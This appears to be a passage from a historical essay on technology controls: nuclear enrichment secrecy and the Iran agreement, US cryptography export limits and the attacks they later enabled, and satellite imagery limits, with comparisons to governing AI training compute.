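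France built a diffusion plant alone, and it produced the highly enriched uranium for the trigger of the first French hydrogen bomb in 1968. The Soviet Union helped China start a diffusion plant and withdrew its help in 1959, but China finished the plant and used the uranium in its first bomb in 1964. Krass concludes that selective secrecy delayed the spread of enrichment for a time but didn't stop either country. Both had governments that wanted a bomb and could pay for a very large factory.

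### The centrifuge

The centrifuge threatened to make the large factory unnecessary. Manhattan Project engineers had tried centrifuges but gave up because the trial machines kept breaking down. According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009), the United States once led in centrifuge design but later decided that the method could not compete with its diffusion plants. Five years later, American spies learned of important Soviet progress.

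Much of this progress came from captured German and Austrian scientists, among them Gernot Zippe, whose team built a short, simple and reliable machine. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Zippe realized how advanced the Soviet designs were at a conference in 1957. The AEC brought him to the University of Virginia to repeat his work, so the United States, which had the most enrichment capacity, learned the better method from a man who had developed it for the Soviet Union.

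In February 1960 the AEC's contractor Union Carbide reported that a small secret centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for a diffusion plant. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), a collection of declassified documents, shows how the Eisenhower administration responded. West German and Dutch scientists were openly developing centrifuges for commercial use, and a German firm had already sold three to Brazil. The United States had blocked that sale in 1954, while it still had occupation powers in Germany, but the Germans delivered the machines a few years later.

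In the summer of 1960, American officials asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to classify new centrifuge work. The arguments against it were good. British experts pointed out that anyone could build an inefficient but workable plant from published information. The Germans feared that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, which they had promised not to have. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned that German industry might see the proposal as a way to protect America's fuel business. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that control "might be an almost entirely impossible thing" but was worth trying.

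All the same, the four governments reached an unwritten understanding by early 1961. Leaks from the negotiations partly gave the secret away, putting the prospect of a cheap bomb on the front pages of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* that October. The practical knowledge of how to make the machines run remained secret, and the Dutch programme's leader, Jacob Kistemaker, thought it might be the key. The United States guarded this knowledge unusually closely. Through 1966, only some 500 to 600 Americans had received clearance for centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

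### Urenco, the closed order book and Khan

The understanding kept the work secret but did not stop it. In 1968 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands decided to pool their centrifuge programmes because they wanted a fuel supply independent of the United States. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which led to the enrichment company Urenco. A committee of the three governments decided on exports and safeguards, and each government had a veto. France organized a second group, Eurodif, to build a large diffusion plant. The Soviet Union also began selling enrichment to France, so the United States was no longer the West's only supplier.

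By the summer of 1974, according to an official's account in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the United States had contracts to fuel 323,000 megawatts of reactors, all that its three enrichment plants could support even after planned improvements. It then took no new orders for five years. A 1979 memorandum, also in the NRC files, describes the loss of foreign customers as a trend in the wrong direction and says that Congress and the administration wanted the country to be a reliable supplier again.

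Urenco and Eurodif both predate the closure, so it didn't create the competition. But it gave foreign utilities a practical reason to sign with another supplier, and each lost contract reduced American influence over how the customer used its reactors. A supplier that stops expanding while demand is growing gives up part of its monopoly, whatever its reasons.

The secrecy failed at about the same time. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs from the Urenco programme. The designs were not enough on their own, so Khan and his colleagues also bought parts and machine tools through front companies and secret purchasing networks, and Pakistan built a plant at Kahuta. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls the Western effort to stop Pakistan half-hearted, because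 Cold War priorities came first. Khan's network later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya.

### Controls on suppliers, and pressure on allies

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor it had acquired for peaceful purposes. Within a year the main exporters of nuclear technology were meeting privately in London. The group grew from seven countries to fifteen, including the Soviet Union, and is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 it published non-binding guidelines that called for restraint in exporting enrichment plants and plants that extract plutonium from used fuel.

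Direct pressure had clearer results, and it worked best on countries that depended on another country for their defence. France had agreed to build plutonium-extraction plants for South Korea and Pakistan, and Taiwan had an option on one. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection, and both gave up the plants when Washington objected. Pakistan refused, but France eventually stopped helping it. Brazil kept a contract with West Germany that included an enrichment plant.

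In 1977 President Carter also tried to set an example by indefinitely deferring commercial plutonium extraction in the United States, and he asked other countries to do the same. France, Britain and Japan refused. Some critics accused the Americans of trying to hold back a field where they were behind, and noted that a country with so much uranium could easily do without plutonium. West Germany dropped a large plant a few years later, officially because of protests at home, although Krass reports strong signs of American and Soviet pressure. Other governments still expected to profit from the technology, and the American halt gave them no reason to change their plans.

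### How many countries could build centrifuges

Kemp's later work challenges the idea that technology controls kept most countries from enriching uranium. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied about twenty national programmes and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, gives a slightly different count of thirteen states, out of twenty, that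 built enrichment plants without outside help.

The best evidence on how quickly centrifuge enrichment can be learned comes from an American experiment. Starting in 1960, a Union Carbide team of no more than fifteen people learned to make every component and had a cascade running at 80% efficiency within fifteen months. They had Zippe's results and an experienced nuclear contractor behind them, so a developing country would have needed longer. A 1964 Union Carbide study, also described by the National Security Archive, estimated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a small secret plant, or five with some knowledge of American work. A country such as Brazil or India would need nine years, or seven with that knowledge. By this estimate, keeping the American work secret would delay a plant by two or three years.

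*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on smuggling and export controls, argues that the countries that wanted bombs, such as Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on questionable or illegal purchases abroad. If so, Kemp's total is misleading, because it includes countries like Sweden and Italy, which had strong industries and never built a weapon. Export controls need to stop only the states that want a bomb, and those have often been less capable.

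But buying abroad doesn't prove that a country had no alternative. A. Q. Khan's designs and suppliers were available and looked like a short cut, though Burr notes that experts disagree over whether they were. The historian Feroz Khan thinks they gave Iran a head start, while Kemp believes Iran would have done better with the simpler Soviet type of machine. Kemp accepts that controls make advanced centrifuges harder to build and add to the difficulties of a badly run programme. He gives Libya, and possibly Iraq, as examples of states that failed mainly because they could not manage research and development.

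Both sides can explain the delays, so the dispute is mostly about what happens when a competent government is determined to go ahead. Kemp has the stronger case here, because controls slowed such governments by some years, and most countries that could enrich chose not to build a bomb because they did not want one enough to risk their alliances and trade. Kemp therefore wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek weapons. The delay still has some value, since a few years can be long enough for a government to change its mind or lose power.

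### The cap on Iran

Iran built its first centrifuges with help from Khan's network and kept the programme largely secret until 2002. By 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride. For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. Inspectors would monitor its mines, centrifuge workshops and enrichment plants.

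The limits reinforced each other. The permitted stock contained about 203 kg of uranium, which would yield less than 8 kg at 90%, well under the 20 kg in Krass's example. To get the rest, Iran would have had to start from natural uranium. Its old centrifuges each did about one unit of work a year, so all 5,060 could have made about 26 kg of 90% uranium in a year. This fits the Obama administration's estimate that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The estimate covered only known plants, but inspectors also watched mines and workshops because a secret plant would need uranium and machines.

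Critics objected that the main limits would expire and that Iran could keep developing better centrifuges in the meantime. During the negotiations, Jenkins had asked whether a deep cut in the number of centrifuges was worth risking the whole agreement, if technology controls can never be more than a hurdle. Judging by the arithmetic, the cut seems to have mattered for warning time, but it did much less to settle whether Iran would later want a bomb.

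President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran waited more than a year before exceeding the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April, and also cut back inspections. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of 60% uranium on 13 June 2025 (cited in EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). By the agency's rule of thumb, this would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and Iran had already done 98% of the enrichment work needed.

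On that day Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States joined in nine days later. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the IAEA in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. That September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had had virtually no access to Iranian nuclear sites for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

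By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). It also could not establish the size or location of the uranium stock. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

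The bombing did more damage to Iran's known centrifuges than any agreement had, and Iran will need time to replace them. But it left a stock of enriched uranium that nobody outside Iran can account for, and a small hidden plant could finish enriching it. Under the agreement, inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had and where it was. Supporters of the strikes can fairly answer that the agreement had collapsed long before June 2025, and that its limit on centrifuges would soon have expired anyway. The cap worked while both sides kept the agreement, but it gave Iran little reason to continue after the United States stopped doing its part.

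### Comparing enrichment with AI training

Uranium enrichment appeals as a model to people who want to control AI because enrichment and AI both need scarce equipment and a lot of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Only countries whose AI regulation passed an international inspection could import the chips. Belfield points out that chips have tighter chokepoints than nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

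The political conditions may be harder to copy. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1970 treaty was possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers see a similar benefit in restraint.

A trained model also resembles enriched uranium in a limited technical sense. Both preserve earlier work, so a developer can improve a model with further training instead of starting again. But a kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb, and inspectors can weigh it, while a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Khan needed years of purchasing and construction to turn stolen drawings into enriched uranium, whereas someone who steals weights needs only enough chips to run the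 model. The limit on stocks that was central to the Iran agreement therefore has no close equivalent for AI models.

Large training runs are easier to spot than centrifuges. Belfield estimates that the biggest run possible in 2030 would need five gigawatts, more than a thousand times the power of the small centrifuge plant that worried American officials in 1960. In this respect AI training still resembles the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, warned in 1961 that the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant were "very poor". Training runs could also become hard to detect if developers find methods that need much less computing or spread a run over many small sites. Belfield accepts that either would weaken his proposals.

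The technical requirements also change faster for AI than for uranium enrichment. A kilogram of 90% uranium takes 193 units to produce, as it did in 1945. Centrifuges made each unit cheaper, but they did not change that number or the enrichment level a bomb needs. Kemp makes the related point that weapons technology has stayed still while the abilities of states have grown. With AI, algorithmic progress would force negotiators to keep lowering any limit on training compute, and they have no formula like V(x) for calculating how far a model is from becoming dangerous.

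## Cryptography: secret research, short keys and export licences

Encryption is harder to control than centrifuges, which inspectors can count, because it needs only a computer and a method that is easy to copy. The United States still spent about 25 years trying to slow the spread of strong encryption. At first it relied on the NSA, which employed most of the country's experts. When academics and companies took up the subject in the 1970s, the government turned to secrecy orders, export licences and a chip that would give it a copy of every key. It kept improving its own codes and codebreaking throughout.

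### Why key length limits strength

Encryption turns a message into unreadable text, and a key turns it back. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. If the method has no shortcut, the attacker must try keys one by one in a brute-force attack. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. Key length therefore caps a cipher's strength, and a regulator can set that cap by specifying a maximum number of bits.

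A fixed key length gives less protection every year because computers get faster. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's report requested by Congress, assumed that processing speed for a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, brute force becomes about 1,000 times easier every 15 years. A cipher loses one bit of effective strength every 18 months, so a 56-bit key takes about 24 years to become as easy to break as a 40-bit key was at the start.

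### The NSA and the Data Encryption Standard

Before the 1970s a few American companies sold encryption equipment, but the government classified the most advanced techniques and kept them largely for soldiers, diplomats and spies. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Department of Commerce, invited the public to submit a cipher for protecting unclassified government data. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the bureau's successor, NIST, the bureau wanted to publish the whole method so that security would depend only on the key. It asked the NSA to help judge the candidates. Few people responded, so the bureau issued a second call in 1974. IBM then offered a cipher based on its earlier work for a cash-transaction system, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

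IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, while DES had a 56-bit key. Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher so that it could read the traffic, or had hidden a backdoor in it. In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the public summary of a classified inquiry. The committee found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data at each step. But it found no tampering and concluded that IBM had made the decisions itself.

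Scientists disagreed about how long a 56-bit key would remain secure. At a workshop in August 1976, officials said a brute-force attack with their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought someone could build a special machine for $10 to $12 million that would take six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most scientists consulted by the Senate committee expected DES to be more than adequate for five to ten years.

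Later research cleared the NSA of one suspicion by showing that some of its changes to the S-boxes had made DES stronger against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of similar messages. Few people outside IBM and the NSA knew of this attack when the NSA made these changes, and IBM had declined to explain its design fully because the NSA asked it not to. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes an NSA evaluator named George, who said that American banks and agencies would depend on DES and so "It had to be as good as advertised." He added that his colleagues never expected DES to last so long and had not planned for lengthening the key.

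George's account is compatible with the critics' complaint about the key. If a cipher has a short key but no other weakness, only an attacker who can afford to try an enormous number of keys can break it. In 1977 the NSA was the organization most likely to have the money, but the available evidence doesn't establish that it chose 56 bits for this reason.

### Secrecy orders and the voluntary review of papers

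The NSA had no equivalent of the "born secret" rule for atomic weapons, so it had to rely on narrower laws. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that some of its members' papers and discussions might break export law, because foreigners could read or hear them. Martin Hellman and other researchers at Stanford University learned of the warning when they were about to present new work. They consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

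Patent law gave the government a more direct power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency objects to publication, the office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order can cover work done without government money, and the government can renew it every year. In 1978 the NSA prompted such an order against George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, for an encryption device. The government lifted it after he and his university protested. Secrecy orders were a poor tool against academics because they apply only to people who seek a patent and cannot undo earlier publication.

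The NSA also tried to gain influence through research funding. When Leonard Adleman, a mathematician, applied to the National Science Foundation in 1980 for a grant that included work on cryptography, the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified research in the field. That would have let it review every proposal to decide whether the work should be secret. The White House decided that both agencies should continue funding the research.

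The two sides settled on a voluntary arrangement. The NSA asked the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to set up a study group, and the group proposed that researchers send their papers to the agency before publishing them. The review began in 1980 as a two-year experiment and was still running in 1996. By then the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council saw no lasting effect on academic work. The arrangement avoided a court fight over free speech, but it could not stop a researcher from publishing an important discovery.

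### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver use the same key, so they first have to share it safely, for example by courier. The Stanford work solved this old problem with public-key cryptography, which needs no courier. In one form, each user has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

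Another form lets two strangers agree on a key over an open line. They publicly choose a prime number p and a base g. One picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, mod p, and both get the same key, gᵃᵇ mod p. With p = 23, g = 5 and secret numbers 4 and 3, they send each other 4 and 10, and both get 18. To find the key, an eavesdropper who sees the 4 and the 10 has to work out one of the secret numbers, which is easy when p is 23 but impractical when p is long enough.

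Hellman and his colleague Whitfield Diffie published this method in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Adleman, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invented the first widely used cipher with two keys, now called RSA after their initials. To break it, an attacker has to find the two large primes whose product forms part of the public key.

None of them knew that GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, already had both methods. James Ellis had shown in 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange in 1974. GCHQ made little use of the discoveries and kept them secret until 1997.

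| Idea | Found in secret | Found in public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | 1970, GCHQ | 1976, Stanford | 6 years |
| The RSA method | 1973, GCHQ | 1977, MIT | 4 years |
| Key exchange | 1974, GCHQ | 1976, Stanford | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier, IBM and the NSA | 1990, Israeli academics | About 16 years |

GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted about as long as the American atomic monopoly, even though nobody leaked the secret. Academics were working on a problem that computer networks were making urgent, and they needed no ore or factory to solve it. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer, probably because few outsiders had reason to look for ways to attack a modern cipher before DES was published. Secret ideas seem to last longer when few people need them. GCHQ gained little from being first, because by the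 time most people had a use for public-key cryptography, they could read about it in a journal.

### Export licences and the 40-bit limit

By the 1980s the government could no longer contain the knowledge, so it relied mainly on controlling products. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The department relied heavily on the NSA's advice, and no court could review its decisions. Until 1983 every export needed a separate licence.

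Software makers negotiated a partial exemption in 1992. They could export mass-market programs under the Department of Commerce's lighter rules if the programs used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key. If a program used a public key to deliver the 40-bit key, the public key could be up to 512 bits long. Public keys have to be longer because factoring a large number is much easier than trying every possible key of the same length. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

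The government made exceptions where weak encryption would obviously do harm. Products built only for banking transactions could use encryption of any strength, and American companies could usually get licences to use stronger encryption in their foreign offices. Products that only confirmed a user's identity, without hiding any data, also faced lighter rules. The exceptions didn't always help. Many sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking identities, removed all its encryption code to avoid trouble, including the code it needed to check identities. American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*, from 1996, reported that the NSA had resisted banks' attempts to adopt Triple-DES, which applies DES three times, and had given no reason.

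Software also made it hard to say what an export was. In 1994 officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could leave the country freely, but a diskette with the same programs needed a licence. The government also controlled some products that contained no encryption if they had an interface for adding it.

Companies also had legal ways around the rules. A company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, which owned the two approved ciphers, announced in 1996 that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything the company could easily export.

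### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. The government feared a mass market in telephones that the police could not tap, and in April 1993 it proposed its own standard. The Clipper chip would encrypt calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. In return for the extra strength, the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. This arrangement was called key escrow.

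Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. AT&T put the chip in its telephone. That summer Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that a user could keep the strong encryption and bypass the escrow.

Before each conversation, a Clipper device sent a block of data containing the conversation's key, encrypted with the chip's own key so that the police could recover it. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long. Blaze could therefore try random blocks until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on the prototype he tested. The receiving chip would accept that block, but the police could not recover the key from it. The wait was too long for a telephone call but tolerable for files or e-mail.

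Blaze's result showed the risk of relying on a secret design that only a few people had reviewed. It did not prove that key escrow was unworkable, because a better design could have used a longer check. Clipper's more basic problem was that customers could buy or download encryption without escrow. The government then tried to make escrow attractive by linking it to exports. In 1995 it offered to relax export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. Vice President Al Gore said in July 1996 that looser export rules depended on the industry's acceptance of escrow, according to American Banker.

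### Breaking 40 bits, then 56

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. Using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, he found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half the possible keys. The message was a test order with an invented name and address, but a real order would have been just as easy to break. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with one graphics computer that cost $83,000.

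The National Research Council published its report that May. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate cryptography policy properly without seeing the secret evidence. The committee wanted the government to gradually relax export controls but not abolish them. It recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export immediately and raising the limit as computers improved. Sellers would have to give the government full technical details of their products, which would help the NSA without exposing any customer's key. The National Research Council expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organizations could break it.

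That forecast proved wrong two years later. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and could have tried every possible key in about nine days.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them on the MIT student's computer, 1996 | Time on the foundation's machine, 1998 |
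|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years | About 10²⁰ years |

The 1976 prediction of a $72 million machine was close. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a machine that could search every DES key in a day would have fallen from $72 million in 1990 to about $1.8 million in 1998. Enough copies of the foundation's machine to finish in a day would have cost about $2.3 million. The decline of the 56-bit cap was predictable, at least roughly, more than twenty years ahead. The government had reviewed DES every five years and renewed it each time.

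The US government loosened its export rules in steps. In late 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Department of Commerce in charge of its export. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. It also let programmers put open-source encryption on the internet if they notified the government.

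A lawsuit had added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of a cipher he had written as a graduate student, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first. As with the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, the government changed course before a higher court could settle how far it may restrict private technical knowledge.

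In 2001 the United States replaced DES with the Advanced Encryption Standard, which has keys of at least 128 bits. Two Belgians designed the cipher, which won an open international competition. In 2003 the NSA approved it for top-secret information.

### How a cap on encryption weakened security at home

American law never limited the encryption people could use inside the United States, but the export cap weakened it there too. Software companies made about half their sales abroad, and many sold one weaker version everywhere rather than pay to market and maintain two. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in shops and a 40-bit version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, and American customers had to replace part of the software to get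 anything stronger.

Strong encryption at home was also of limited use to a company with weak encryption abroad. The National Research Council described a break-in at a multinational's offices in China, where the intruders apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but export rules made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

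These cases support a general objection to capping a defensive technology. Encryption protects ordinary users as well as a government's targets, and a weak key leaves all of them exposed to anyone who can break it. In 1992, a message encrypted with a 40-bit key might have been readable mainly to a large intelligence agency, but four years later a student could read it. The government could not choose a key length that only the NSA would ever be able to break, because other people's computers kept improving.

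The damage in the 1990s was probably modest. The committee blamed the insecurity of computer networks mostly on careless users and badly made products, not on inadequate encryption technology. It also thought that wide use of 40-bit encryption would have improved security considerably, since most data was not encrypted.

A less predictable harm from the export rules emerged in 2015. In the 1990s, web browsers and servers had to support both strong and export-grade encryption, so they began each connection by agreeing on which to use. Export ciphers had officially been obsolete since 2000, according to slides from OSSIR (2015), a French computer-security association, but programmers left them in place for compatibility after the law changed. That March, researchers at INRIA and elsewhere announced FREAK, an attack that exploited these leftover ciphers.

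The attacker had to sit between a browser and a server, for example on a public wireless network. When the browser requested normal RSA encryption, the attacker changed the request to one for the export version. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the key, which took hours and cost about $100, and impersonate the server.

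Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that on 3 March, 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA keys. Operators fixed most of them within a week, which cut the figure to 6.5%. The exposed websites included those of the White House and the NSA, and the FBI's page for public tips, according to *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green.

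Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites with encryption still accepted 512-bit export-grade primes. Most of these sites used the same prime, so an attacker could spend a week on calculations for that prime and then break each connection in about a minute. They also estimated that a government could do the same for a common 1,024-bit prime, and thought that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done so. If they are right, the NSA kept some of its advantage long after the export controls ended, without needing a legal cap.

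In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, used 40-bit export ciphers in an even older system to break modern connections. When researchers announced it, a third of servers offering encrypted web pages were vulnerable. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) blames the export rules for all three attacks and argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers drafted the protocol.

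These weaknesses would not have existed without the export rules, and they lasted fifteen years in software even though officials could repeal the rules in a day. But others share the blame. Apache's developers added the most common 512-bit prime to their widely used web-server program in 2005, five years after American companies had stopped needing it. FREAK also depended on programming mistakes in browsers. The studies measured how many servers were open to attack, not how many criminals or spies exploited them.

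Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that countries without access to the best frontier AI models will find it harder to defend their computers against attackers who have them. The comparison has limits, because a frontier model can also break into systems, whereas a cipher can only hide information. A cap on AI could therefore reduce the attackers' abilities along with the defenders', and its effect on security would depend on which side could more easily get around it.

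### Whether the export controls failed

By most accounts, the controls failed. Woodward and Rogoyski give the usual reasons: academics published the methods, programmers shared the software, and industry pushed until the government dismantled most of the rules by 2000. They expect open-weight AI models to cause the same difficulty for regulators.

This verdict is based on a goal that the controls' defenders didn't set. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to lose access to foreign communications in the long run. They wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn what companies were building. The controls should therefore be judged by how long they delayed that spread.

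The American government could affect what encryption most people used by holding back American products. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, and very few foreign companies sold word processors, browsers or operating systems with encryption built in. A government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software that had it. Critics could point to a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The company thought foreign products were about as good as American ones. But many of these products were separate programs that users had to find and install, which people rarely bothered to do. The lack of built-in encryption was a more important difference than quality. The National Research Council looked at the manuals of some foreign products and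 found elementary faults, such as a British program that accepted keys of a single character, but it did not think comparable American products were better on average.

The committee accepted that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, but could not say by how much. Few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to, which suggests that many foreigners would not have used it without the controls. Even after the main controls ended, it took some seventeen years, until around the beginning of 2017, for encrypted connections to account for half of the web pages that Firefox users loaded. The cost and trouble of setting up encryption, along with indifference, probably delayed its spread longer than the law did.

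The controls also had little effect on the most important intelligence targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and some of the foreign targets of most interest to the American government already used practically unbreakable encryption. The delay mainly affected small governments, companies and individuals, who used whatever encryption came with their software. Intercepting their messages had some value to the NSA, whose supporters noted that much of the traffic it collected was still unencrypted in 1996. How much useful intelligence that traffic yielded remains secret, so outsiders can measure the policy's harms far better than its benefits.

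## Satellite imagery and positioning: limits on what the public may see

Encryption software spread so easily that American export controls could only slow it. Satellites looked easier to control, because they are expensive to build and few countries can launch them. From the late 1970s the US government limited the sharpness of images from civilian satellites, and in 1990 it began to degrade the public signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS). Neither limit applied to the government's own spy satellites or military receivers. It dropped most of these restrictions over the following decades, largely because other countries could supply what it was withholding.

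### What a metre per pixel shows

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A 1 m image has a hundred pixels for every one in a 10 m image of the same area.

| Resolution | Pixels covering a car | Pixels along an airliner | What an analyst can usually make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Less than a tenth of one | 4 | Runways, large ships, big buildings |
| 1 m | 8 | 40 | Individual cars; a fighter as distinct from a bomber |
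| 0.3 m | 90 | 130 | Types of vehicle, road markings, equipment left in the open |

Limits on resolution don't restrict how often satellites photograph a place. That also matters, because a sharp picture of an airfield is of little use to an attacker once the aircraft have left. Maxar, the American imaging company now called Vantor, advertised 30 cm images of the busiest areas as often as every 20 to 30 minutes.

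### The retreat from ten metres

The first American civil imaging satellite, Landsat 1, had a resolution of about 80 m in 1972. A classified directive of the Carter administration later barred civil satellites from resolutions finer than 10 m. The limit did not affect American users at first, because Landsat still reached only 30 m in 1982. Then France launched SPOT 1 in February 1986 and sold 10 m black-and-white images to customers around the world. News organizations were soon using its pictures of the damaged reactor at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union began selling 5 m images in 1987. Early the next year, President Reagan dropped the American limit, which by then could only hold back American satellites.

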